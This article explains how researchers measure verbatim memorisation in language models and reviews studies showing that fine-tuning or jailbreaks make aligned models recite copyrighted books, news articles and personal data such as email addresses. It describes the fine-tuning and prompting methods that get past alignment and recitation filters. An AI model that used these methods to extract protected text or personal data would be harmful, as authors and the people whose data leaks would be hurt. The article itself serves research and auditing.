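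Some text is so predictable that a model can continue it for a long time without having memorised that particular copy, such as a sequence of numbers or a standard software licence. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, and 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Half came from entries in the training data and half from entries dated after the data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

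| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | Estimated false-positive rate, from newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the apparent copying rate. At 50 tokens it was close to zero, and the only match counted as a false positive was with text that turned out to be in the training data.

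### Where the 50-token minimum comes from

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words of English, before they claim extraction. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) chose this threshold in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, where they looked for repeated passages in a dataset so they could remove the duplicates. They measured how often passages of different lengths had an exact copy elsewhere in the dataset. Matches under 10 tokens were common, and the curve of match frequency against length bent at about that point. They checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to 50 to leave a large margin for error.

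*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calls the 50-token definition "somewhat arbitrary". A different threshold changes the number of passages counted as memorised, but models ranked in the same order at 40, 50 and 100 tokens. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) instead requires a match of more than 160 characters, partly for legal reasons, and cites earlier work that found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters in newspaper articles.

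The number of words per token depends on the text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that 50 tokens averaged only 25 words in a training set that included books, web pages and computer code. A threshold of 50 tokens can therefore cover much less text than a threshold of 50 words.

A strict threshold also misses real memorisation. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes a model trained repeatedly on strings of random tokens, which it could only learn by heart. When the model predicted more than 90% of the tokens correctly, a test that required 50 correct tokens in a row still detected almost nothing. This is because a model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently, will get 50 in a row right only 0.5% of the time. Researchers generally accept such misses because they consider a false claim of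 memorisation worse than a missed case.

### Continuing a known passage

The standard test is prefix continuation. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it writes the suffix exactly. The model normally uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits.

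A model that fails to reproduce a passage when prompted may still have memorised it, because a different prefix might have worked. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from a model with six billion weights when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450. They chose many passages that occur repeatedly in the training data, so these rates don't apply to the training data overall. The wording of the prefix also matters. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but "pi is 3.14159" produced the first 799.

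Prefix continuation works best on base models. Chat models tend to answer a message rather than continue it, so an aligned model may not reproduce a passage it has memorised. This makes comparisons before and after fine-tuning harder to interpret, since a rise in copying may mean only that the tuned model has gone back to continuing text.

Some researchers don't require an exact match. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) gave the model 500 tokens from a book and scored how similar its next 30 tokens were to the original. A similarity score can detect copying even if a word has changed, but 30 tokens is below the usual minimum length, and similar wording can also come from a shared subject or style. Such scores therefore need to be compared with scores on text that the model hasn't seen.

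### Counting the chances

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but most users get text sampled partly at random, and they can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a model reproduces a training text with the probability that it does.

Greedy decoding can miss memorised text. In one example, the model Pythia 12B correctly wrote the first 36 tokens of a memorised 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so greedy decoding picked the wrong one and the output never returned to the original. With ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of writing all 50 tokens correctly.

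Let q be the probability that one sample reproduces the suffix. If the suffix has L tokens, then

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_{<t})$$

where s_t is token number t of the suffix and the probabilities include any limits that the sampling method imposes. The chance that all of n independent samples fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The text counts as extractable with n samples and probability p if

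$$1 - (1 - q)^n \ge p$$

If q is 0.01, the chance of at least one exact reproduction in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It takes 69 samples to reach 50% and 299 to reach 95%. Over 50 tokens, even a q of 0.01 requires the model to give the correct token an average probability of about 91% at each step.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate q without generating any samples. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see those probabilities, so they have to estimate q by sampling and counting.

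The choice of n (the number of samples) and p (the required probability of extracting the passage at least once) can change the result greatly. On 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails, the greedy test extracted 1.3% from a smaller Pythia model, while the probabilistic measure reached 9.04% with enough samples. With p set to 0.5, however, it took more than 17 samples per passage to approach the greedy result. The greedy test can therefore understate what a user could extract through repeated attempts and overstate what someone who asks once or twice would see.

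Extracting a text by repeated sampling is still useful evidence of copying in practice, even though a model could write anything given enough attempts, because unseen text takes far more attempts than training text. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails that the model had not trained on. With p at 0.9 and 500,000 samples, 0.3% of the unseen emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

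Even a very small q can be evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used newer books as a baseline for older ones by the same authors, and found that a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token suffix was higher than any in the newer books. But a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of seeing that suffix, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the baseline and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

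### Measuring long copies

The measures so far test one short suffix at a time. For an output many pages long, the simplest measure is the longest span, meaning the longest unbroken run of words shared with the source. A span of several hundred words is very hard to explain except by memorisation, unless the prompt contained it. However, the longest span doesn't show how much of the book the model can reproduce, and one changed word splits a span in two.

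Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, designed near-verbatim recall to handle long copies with small errors. It has five steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that the output and the book share, then search the text on either side of it in the same way. This gives a list of matching blocks in the order of the book.
2. Join neighbouring blocks separated by at most two words.
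3. Discard blocks with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them.
5. Discard blocks with fewer than 100 matching words.

Both joining steps also require the gaps in the book and in the output to have nearly the same length. The score is then

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining blocks}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

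Suppose a model copies 60 words of a novel, gets the next five wrong, and copies another 45. The gap is too wide for step 2, but step 3 keeps both blocks and step 4 joins them. The joined passage has 105 matching words, since the five wrong ones don't count, and passes the final filter. If the second block had only 15 words, step 3 would discard it, and the remaining 60 would fall short of the 100 needed to pass the final filter. The passage would score zero, although a 60-word copy is well above the usual minimum.

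Near-verbatim recall can also miss passages that the model writes in the wrong order, and it counts repeated passages only once. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model wrote long stretches of the book in sequence, but even a low score can represent a lot of text. Ahmed and colleagues report that a score of 1.3% for *A Game of Thrones* amounted to about 3,700 words.

### Book memorisation coverage

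Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, ask a different question: how much of a book can a tester find somewhere in a large set of outputs? Their prompts contain no long passages from the book. They divide it into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, have GPT-4o summarise each one, and ask the tuned model to expand each summary into prose. They then calculate book memorisation coverage, or bmc@k, where k is the minimum number of matching words:

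1. **Sample.** Generate 100 outputs for each excerpt.
2. **Match.** Compare each output with the whole book, and find every run of at least k consecutive words that appears in both.
3. **Trim.** Remove any stretch of m or more words that also appears in the prompt. Keep what remains of a run only if it still has at least k words.
4. **Pool.** Mark the surviving words in the book as covered, and combine the marks from all the outputs. A word counts once, however many outputs contain it.

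$$\text{bmc@}k = \frac{\text{words of the book in at least one surviving run}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Liu and colleagues set both k and m to 5. An invented passage of 50 words shows how much the choice of k matters:

> The ferry left at half past six, and nobody on the quay waved. Marta sat at the back of the boat with her coat over her knees. By the time the lights of the town had gone, she had counted her money and decided not to write to her brother.

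The prompt contains this summary: "Marta leaves on the evening ferry, sitting with her coat over her knees. She counts her money and chooses not to send her brother a letter." Suppose the model produces two outputs. The first is "The last ferry left at half past six. Marta sat at the back of the boat with her coat over her knees and watched the gulls." The second is "By the time the lights came on, she had decided not to write to her brother."

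| Run shared with the passage | Words matched | Words left after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| ferry left at half past six | 6 | 6 |
| Marta sat at the back of the boat with her coat over her knees | 14 | 8 |
| By the time the lights | 5 | 5 |
| decided not to write to her brother | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 26 |

The prompt contained "with her coat over her knees", so trimming removes those six words. With k at 5, coverage is 26 out of 50, or 52%. With a minimum of 20 or 37 words, it is zero. If one output had instead copied the first 40 words of the passage exactly, and the prompt had shared no phrase of five or more words with them, coverage would be 80% at all three thresholds. With the summary above in the prompt, trimming would split that copy into runs of 21 and 13 words, and coverage would be 68% with k at 5, 42% with a minimum of 20 words and zero with a minimum of 37. A high bmc@5 score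 alone therefore can't show whether it came from long copies, many scattered fragments or a mixture.

Pooling outputs also makes coincidental matches more likely. The formula for probabilistic extraction applies to these matches too, so a common five-word phrase with a 1% chance of appearing in any one output has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the outputs contain about 100 times as much text as the book. He also notes that Liu and colleagues' software counts "don't" as two words, so a five-word match can have fewer than five ordinary words.

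Trimming removes phrases that the model copied directly from the prompt, but not those it could build from the prompt's content. In the summary above, Marta chooses not to send her brother a letter. A capable model could turn this into "decided not to write to her brother" without having seen the passage. Trimming does not remove those seven words because no five of them appear in a row in the summary. Cooper raises this problem in a dispute with Liu and colleagues over what their bmc@5 scores show.

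Pooling can also lengthen a match. Without trimming, the second and third runs in the table would join into a covered block of 19 words, although no single output shared more than 14 words in a row with the passage. Liu and colleagues report the longest span from a single output separately from the longest pooled block, because only the single-output figure shows that the model wrote that much of the book in one go.

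### Negative controls

A negative control is the same test run on text that the model can't have memorised because it wasn't in the training data. Any matches are false positives, so their rate shows how much apparent copying the procedure itself produces. The control needs the same kinds of prompts, number of samples and matching rules as the main test. For example, a model asked to repeat passages from its prompt will repeat unseen passages as readily as those from its training data. Cooper and colleagues confirmed this with 3,000 passages of each kind, and the equal rates show that this test can't detect memorisation.

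The usual control for books is a book published after the model's training cutoff. Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published in July 2025, and none of their four models continued its opening closely enough to pass the first stage of the test. Ma and colleagues used books that the free online library Project Gutenberg had added after the cutoff. This is a weaker control, because a book newly added to Project Gutenberg can have been available elsewhere for years.

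Even a new book can contain old text. One of the controls used by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They removed such quotations before using the book to set a threshold. Leaving them in would have made the threshold too high, and the test would have missed some real memorisation.

When no suitable new text exists, a tester can give the same prompts to a second model trained on different data. Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-Neo, which had trained on the passages, with a GPT-2 model of similar size, which had trained on a different dataset. GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages correctly and GPT-2 about 6%. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. This control is weaker than new text because the two datasets may overlap and the models may differ in ability.

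Controls can also turn a score into a decision about a single passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the passage}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

If nine out of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, p̂ is 10/1,000, or 1%. A tester who claims memorisation only when p̂ is 1% or less will wrongly flag an unseen passage at most 1% of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the passage in source, format and length. It also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 unseen passages should expect up to about 100 false alarms.

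Even short matches can be informative in aggregate if there is a good control, such as new books by the same author. A bmc@5 score of 52% would be good evidence of memorisation if the new books scored 5%, but weak evidence if they scored 50%.

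## Does fine-tuning bring memorised books and articles back out?

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce long passages from its earlier training data, even though the customer never supplied them. Researchers have shown this with news articles and, in 2026, with books. They disagree sharply about how much of a book a model will reproduce.

### News articles from ChatGPT

Aligned chat models at first seemed to resist extraction, because they tend to answer a message rather than continue it. According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, even if such a model did continue a text, its safety training might make it stop.

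In the 2025 version of that work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues got around both obstacles by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. According to Liu and colleagues, the tuned model went back to plain text completion. Given random prompts or the opening words of a document, it produced memorised snippets of at least 50 tokens. Cooper, who worked on the study, writes that these included pieces of *New York Times* articles. They came from OpenAI's earlier training, not the fine-tuning data.

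So the safety training had left these passages in the weights. But the snippets were short, some of the prompts contained part of the original text, and the tuning was meant to undo the model's alignment. A customer with an ordinary commercial purpose would not prompt or tune the model in these ways.

### Turning summaries back into books

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style, a task that a writing-software company might want a model to do. Each prompt contained a summary about half as long as the original passage, the author's name and a target length. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro through the providers' services, and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, with LoRA. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. None of these books was in the fine-tuning data.

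For 30 of the books, the researchers tuned a model on the same author's other books, which gave 329 to 5,736 training examples. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The second design is more informative because an author's books can share phrases or even whole passages, whereas a model is very unlikely to learn the text of *Coraline* from Murakami's novels.

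The main measure was coverage, counting only matches of at least five words and pooled over 100 outputs for each passage. Before tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36%, and no output copied more than 26 words in a row. It complied with the requests but followed the plot in its own words, so the later change was in how it wrote. Because of the cost, the researchers ran this full baseline only on GPT-4o, though a preliminary test of the other two models gave similar results.

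After fine-tuning, average coverage was 35.2% in the same-author set and 48.5% in the Murakami set. This difference doesn't show that Murakami is better training data than an author's own books, because the two sets contain different books and the Murakami set includes many bestsellers. Books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70). When the researchers repeated the test with five random pairs of training and test authors, the results closely matched those for Murakami.

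| Book and tuned model | Tuned on | Coverage, aligned GPT-4o → tuned model | Longest span in one output | Separate spans over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | Murakami | 7.9% → 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini-2.5-Pro | Murakami | 8.5% → 85.1% | 445 words | 1,379 |
| *A Game of Thrones*, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Murakami | 10.8% → 72.1% | 452 words | 1,510 |
| *Never Let Me Go*, GPT-4o | Same author | 8.4% → 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
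| *The Client*, GPT-4o | Murakami | 7.7% → 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis*, GPT-4o | Murakami | 5.2% → 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Same author | 4.2% → 32.8% | 406 words | 49 |
| *On Beauty*, GPT-4o | Same author | 4.7% → 25.3% | 19 words | 0 |

The longest copied span in any single output was over 460 words, more than a typical printed page. Copying could also start partway through an output. Given a summary of a dinner party in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah*, the tuned GPT-4o invented much of the early conversation, then reproduced about 200 words of the main character's speech exactly.

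The table also shows that books with higher coverage don't always have longer copied passages. *The Client* has higher coverage than *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, but no output copied more than 20 words of it in a row.

### Most of the coverage comes from short matches

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of these results, partly because people involved in copyright lawsuits had asked him about citing them. He accepts the long spans as genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in leading models. But he objects to the coverage figures, especially the headline claim that models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

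Cooper's first complaint is that a minimum match of five words is far too short, since the usual minimum is about 37. Pooling the outputs makes this worse. If one output out of 30,000 contains a five-word phrase that occurs six times in the book, the method marks all six places as covered. Cooper found that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20% to 51%, even though no output copied more than 20 words in a row from the passage the model was asked to write.

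He couldn't tell how much of the total came from short matches, because the paper didn't report match lengths. A version from November 2026 reports them, assigning each covered word to the longest match that contains it, but doesn't cite his critique.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, same author | Share of covered words, Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
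| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Over three quarters of the coverage comes from matches of fewer than ten words, so Liu and colleagues' own figures support Cooper on this point, although they cite the 5.6% as evidence that coverage doesn't come from short, generic matches. Under a stricter rule that counts only spans of at least 50 words, multiplying the averages gives a rough coverage of about 2.7% of a typical book in the Murakami set and 0.6% in the same-author set. In a 100,000-word novel, that would be 2,700 and 600 words.

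Tuned models reproduced much more of a few books than of the average book. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in spans of more than 50 words, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Gemini-2.5-Pro did so for 41.6% of *Sapiens*. For these books, a tuned model can write out a large part of the text even when short matches are excluded.

For 26 of the 30 less famous books in the same-author set, at least one fine-tuned model also copied a span of 37 words or more. The aligned GPT-4o did this for none of them. A few borderline spans may be slightly shorter than 37 words because of how the software counts contractions. By the usual standard for extraction, fine-tuning brought back at least some memorised text from most of the books, though usually only a small part of each.

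The pooled blocks are much longer than any passage a user would have seen in a single output. For GPT-4o, the longest pooled block in *Sapiens* was 1,868 words, but the longest span in any one output was 327 words.

### Could a model rebuild the wording from the summary?

Cooper's second complaint is that the tuned models could have built short matches from the words of the summaries, and trimming wouldn't remove those matches. GPT-4o was told to name the characters and keep the sentences in their original order when it wrote the summaries, so they gave the models a lot of material for such matches.

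The released code makes this more likely for GPT-4o. During both tuning and testing, a system prompt told it to use every sentence of the summary in order and skip no detail. The paper doesn't mention this prompt. Cooper found no such instruction in the code for Gemini and DeepSeek, which makes the three models harder to compare.

The November version measures how much of each passage its summary revealed. On average, a summary contained about 20% of the passage's content words and 57% of its proper nouns. Liu and colleagues then checked whether passages with more revealing summaries led to longer copies. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09, which is almost no relationship.

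This is good evidence that the summaries didn't cause the long copies, though Cooper had already said that a model couldn't plausibly assemble a 200-word copy from a summary. The check used only the longest match for each passage, so it doesn't show how many of the five-to-nine-word matches, which make up most of the coverage, came from words in the prompt.

Another result rules out leakage more directly. The fine-tuned models often copied a different passage from the one the prompt described. Among copied spans longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's came from elsewhere in the book, as did 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. A summary of one scene can't leak the wording of another unless the book repeats that wording. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts all produced text from the same passage.

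The copied passages were also 4.4 times as likely as random passages to be among the 10% most similar in meaning to those in the prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that models store books as a web of associations, in which a theme or an author's name can lead to memorised text. That is plausible, but the result would also fit a simpler explanation in which similar prompts make similar words more likely, and a few of those words are enough to start a memorised passage.

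A customer who tunes a model to imitate an author might publish that author's sentences without knowing it. The experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in normal use, because every prompt came from a detailed summary of a real passage, while a novelist using such a tool would describe their own scenes.

### No test on books the models had never seen

Cooper also objects that the paper lacks a proper negative control, such as the same test on books published after the models' training data ended.

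Liu and colleagues report two weaker controls in the November version. First, they compared each of the 30 same-author books directly with three unrelated books. On average, phrases from one book covered only 0.9% of another. They then compared each book with what the tuned models had written from summaries of an unrelated book, and average coverage was 11.1%.

They read these figures as a floor well below the main results. But 11.1% is higher than the 7.0% that the aligned GPT-4o averages on the same 30 books, even with the correct summaries. The tuned models matched more of a book while writing about something else. Tuning on novels probably made their prose more like ordinary fiction, which increases chance matches with any novel, so some of the rise after tuning comes from a change of style.

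The true floor may be higher still, because prompts in the main test could leak names and events from the book the researchers were checking for copies, while prompts in this control described a different book. A control on unseen books would include that leakage too, but nobody knows what score it would give.

The result for *The Love Hypothesis* suggests that coverage by chance could be high. GPT-4o's coverage of that book was 43.0%, but no output copied more than 17 words of the passage it was asked to write. The model may have memorised many fragments of the novel but no long passages. Or a popular romance may use so many common phrases that a model with a good summary can match two fifths of it by chance. Without a control, we can't tell which explanation is right.

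Cooper accepts that short matches could count as evidence with such a control. Until someone runs that control, a coverage score of 43% doesn't show that the model has memorised 43% of a book.

### Does the training text matter?

To find out what makes models reproduce memorised text, Liu and colleagues tuned them on either Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, or stories written by a language model, then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Tuning on Woolf gave results close to those for Murakami on every measure. The synthetic stories had a much weaker effect.

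The table gives coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* and the longest span in one output.

| Tuned on | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (aligned model) | 6.3%, 18 words | not reported | not reported |
| Synthetic stories | 19.4%, 18 words | 28.2%, 64 words | 20.3%, 90 words |
| Murakami's novels | 72.3%, 425 words | 70.8%, 326 words | 50.6%, 244 words |

Liu and colleagues describe the result of tuning on synthetic stories as "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that 19.4% can't be treated as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results. For GPT-4o, coverage tripled after tuning on synthetic stories, but the longest copied span stayed at 18 words, which is a good reason to trust the spans more than the coverage. The other two models wrote some longer copies after the same tuning, so tuning on text that was never in the pretraining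 data may also bring out a little memorised material.

The researchers think this happens because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the synthetic stories were not. On this account, tuning a model on text it has already seen would restore its access to the rest of what it stored. They cite Kotha and Liang (2026), who found that repeating pretraining data during fine-tuning revives knowledge from pretraining even when the new task is unrelated.

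Cooper suggests that real literary prose may instead teach a model to turn a detailed summary into book-like wording. That could explain many short matches, but not why GPT-4o's longest copied passage grew from 18 words to 425, because skill at writing fiction wouldn't let a model guess 425 words of Atwood in the right order.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that overlap with pretraining is the cause. Woolf's novels also differ from machine-written stories in vocabulary, sentence length and much else, and any of these differences might be the cause instead. Tuning on human-written novels too new to be in the pretraining data would separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only one test book, which all three models seem to have memorised unusually well.

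Whichever explanation is right, the result for Woolf means that a company could tune a model entirely on books it is free to use and still end up with one that recites books under copyright. Checking the licence of the tuning data wouldn't reveal the problem.

### One model before and after safety training

Outsiders can't see how GPT-4o and Gemini behaved before safety training. Meta has released both base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-405B, so Liu and colleagues could test the model on the same books at three stages.

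The base model reached coverage of up to 92.0%, with matches as long as 2,680 words. In the aligned version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, about what a model might reach by chance, judging by the controls. After fine-tuning on Murakami, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although all the tuning data were in English.

This is the clearest evidence that alignment can hide memorised text without removing it, as one would expect from the RLHF objective. The coverage figures for Llama have the same weaknesses as the others, and short matches probably inflate them at every stage. But a match of 2,680 words in the base model can't be an accident, and the aligned model comes from the same pretraining.

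The aligned model may have stopped reciting because safety training taught it not to copy, or because it learned to write like a chat assistant, which makes the exact words of a novel less likely. This test can't distinguish between the two, but GPT-4o's behaviour fits the second explanation better, since it paraphrased in response to the prompts instead of refusing. If that explanation is right, a customer could undo this protection by training the model to write like a novelist, without weakening its refusals.

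### Did the models learn from the same copies?

The three tuned models had high coverage of largely the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between each pair. They also tended to match the same words within a book. Sampling is partly random, so even two batches of outputs from one model differ, but the overlap between different models was 90% to 97% of the overlap between batches from the same model. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers trained on much of the same text.

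That is fairly likely, but the high agreement has other possible causes. All three models received the same summaries, so any phrase from a book that leaked into a summary reached all three. Any model would also score well on a book full of common expressions. In some cases, the models agreed less on long copied passages. For *Fifty Shades of Grey*, coverage was 79% for GPT-4o, 53% for Gemini and 56% for DeepSeek, while the numbers of spans over 20 words were 716, 69 and 24. Google's filter against recitation blocked some of Gemini's answers, which may explain Gemini's low count but not DeepSeek's.

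To find out where the models got the text, Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages, which together contain more than eight trillion tokens, for up to 50 of the longest copied spans from each book. About 61% of the spans, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. By contrast, 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models learned from complete pirated copies.

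The 90% figure depends on exact matching, which counts a different capital letter or comma as a miss. When the researchers ignored case and punctuation, only about 13% of the longest spans were missing, so most of them were on the web in nearly the same form. The two collections are also not the ones that OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek used, and a book's presence in Library Genesis doesn't prove that a particular company trained on it. The search rules out neither source, and the link between a book's popularity and its coverage suggests that quotations and copies online contributed.

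This uncertainty doesn't weaken the finding about fine-tuning. The text of *Sapiens* came from a model's earlier training, whether through a website or a pirated file, and not from fine-tuning on Murakami.

### What the experiment cost

Security researchers usually report what an attack costs, because the price affects who would attempt it. Cooper says he raised this privately with Liu's team in March 2026, before they published. He estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 with OpenAI's discount for bulk jobs, while the fine-tuning cost only about $300. The three models together generated the equivalent of more than 24,000 books.

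That works out at roughly $140 per book for GPT-4o, and the result is a set of fragments mixed with invented text. A user would need a copy of the book to write the prompts and pick out the correct fragments. Cooper therefore rejects the suggestion that readers might use this method instead of buying books, and on the evidence so far he is right. Courts may weigh that question differently from the technical one, as a later section explains.

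The price for a single passage is much lower. At the list prices Cooper quotes, 100 attempts at a 400-word passage would cost about a dollar once the model was tuned. An author who wanted to show that a model had memorised a particular page could easily afford that, as could a company that wanted to check its own writing tool.

### Extraction without fine-tuning

Some models reproduce memorised books without further fine-tuning. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues tested four hosted models as their providers served them, by asking each to continue a book and then to keep going. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak (a prompt altered to get past a model's refusals). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when jailbroken, wrote out some entire books almost word for word, reproducing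 95.8% of the text in one case. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts to get started and eventually refused to continue, after reproducing 4.0%.

These percentages measure near-verbatim recall, which counts only long blocks of text, so Cooper's criticism of five-word matches doesn't apply to them. Cooper also worked on this study. The percentages are for individual books, some of them very famous, and can't be treated as representative of books in general.

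In the preliminary test by Liu and colleagues, the untuned Gemini 2.5 Pro did not recite the books when given plot summaries. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the same model the opening of a novel, it recited most of the text. The low scores before tuning therefore show how aligned models respond to summaries, and they understate how much text a user could extract from some of those models in other ways.

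Tuning made the models recite books even when the prompt contained neither an attack nor a long passage from the book. Tuning may matter most for a model like GPT-4.1, which mostly resisted direct requests, but neither study tried both methods on the same model and book. Newer models, which may have different training text and protections, have since replaced all of the hosted models in the two studies.

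## Does fine-tuning expose personal data the model learned earlier?

A tuned model can leak personal data from the developer's earlier training, such as email addresses that the aligned model no longer gives out. It can also leak data from the customer's tuning file, such as names in patient records. Both kinds of leak are harder to measure than copying from books and articles. An email address is far shorter than 50 tokens, so a match isn't long enough to rule out chance, and a model can often guess an address from the person's name.

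### Why a correct address may be a guess

A model that has never seen John Smith's email address could still reasonably answer "john.smith@gmail.com". Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer a prompt gives away:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

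The overlap score excludes spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it is the average of separate scores for the name and the domain, weighted by their lengths. For example, the prompt "The email of John Smith is" contains all nine letters of the name "johnsmith" and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of the domain "gmail". The overlap is 13/14, or 0.93.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual base models with public training data, the largest with 13 billion weights. Given a name, and in some prompts a phone number too, the models produced the right email address at most 0.11% of the time, and most of those were Gmail addresses. Given the 100 tokens that came before an address in the training data, the largest model got 1.08% right, mostly where the prompt already contained nearly the whole address. When prompts overlapped with the address to the same degree, the models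 did almost as well on addresses that weren't in the training data.

The result from Luo and colleagues means that researchers have to subtract the addresses a model guessed before they can claim it memorised any. It doesn't show that tuned models never reveal memorised addresses, because the study didn't cover fine-tuning and its models are small by current standards.

### The Janus experiment

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten people's names and email addresses from the Enron collection, about 500,000 emails that a US regulator had made public. They then asked the model for the addresses of 1,000 other people in the collection, and it gave 699 correctly. Without fine-tuning, the model usually answered jailbreak prompts with an address, but none were correct.

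Chen and colleagues argue that the model had learned these addresses in pretraining and lost access to them during later training, and that a few examples restored it. But ten examples can also teach a model the usual format of an Enron address. They checked for this effect using GPT-2 models trained on the emails and then on Wikipedia text. After tuning on 30 examples, the largest model recovered 35.2% of all the addresses but only 3.7% of those outside Enron's domain. For a smaller GPT-2 model, a single example raised recovery from almost zero to 15.5%, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning the format.

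Guessing doesn't explain all of the recovered data. Tuning raised the largest model's recovery of social security numbers from 0.06% to 2.1%, and a nine-digit number can't be guessed from a username. Llama-2-7b, which Chen and colleagues tuned on 100 examples through Microsoft's Azure service, recovered no Enron addresses, which would be surprising if knowing the format were enough.

The main result is ambiguous because Chen and colleagues could only presume that GPT-3.5 had trained on the Enron emails, and they didn't compare people in its training data with similar people outside it. The 69.9% figure therefore doesn't show what share of the addresses the model had memorised.

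### A matched model that had never seen the addresses

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in a small model, GPT-2 Medium. They trained it on 3,000 name-address pairs from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until it could give only 42 of 100 target addresses. A short LoRA run on 50 pairs that the model had written itself raised this to an average of 63. They then added the same LoRA adapters to a matched model that had never seen the 100 targets.

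| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model that had seen the targets | 42% | 63% |
| Same model, tuned only on unrelated names | 42% | 57% |
| Matched model that had never seen the targets | 13% | 13% |
| Names paired with random addresses | 1% | 1% |
| Addresses outside Enron's domain | 46% | 47% |

The matched model's 13% is an estimate of the share of addresses a model could guess. Since tuning didn't raise it, better guessing probably doesn't explain the 21-point gain in the other model. But Li and colleagues trained the adapters on the model that had seen the targets, so the adapters may have worked less well on the matched model. Training new adapters on the matched model would test this.

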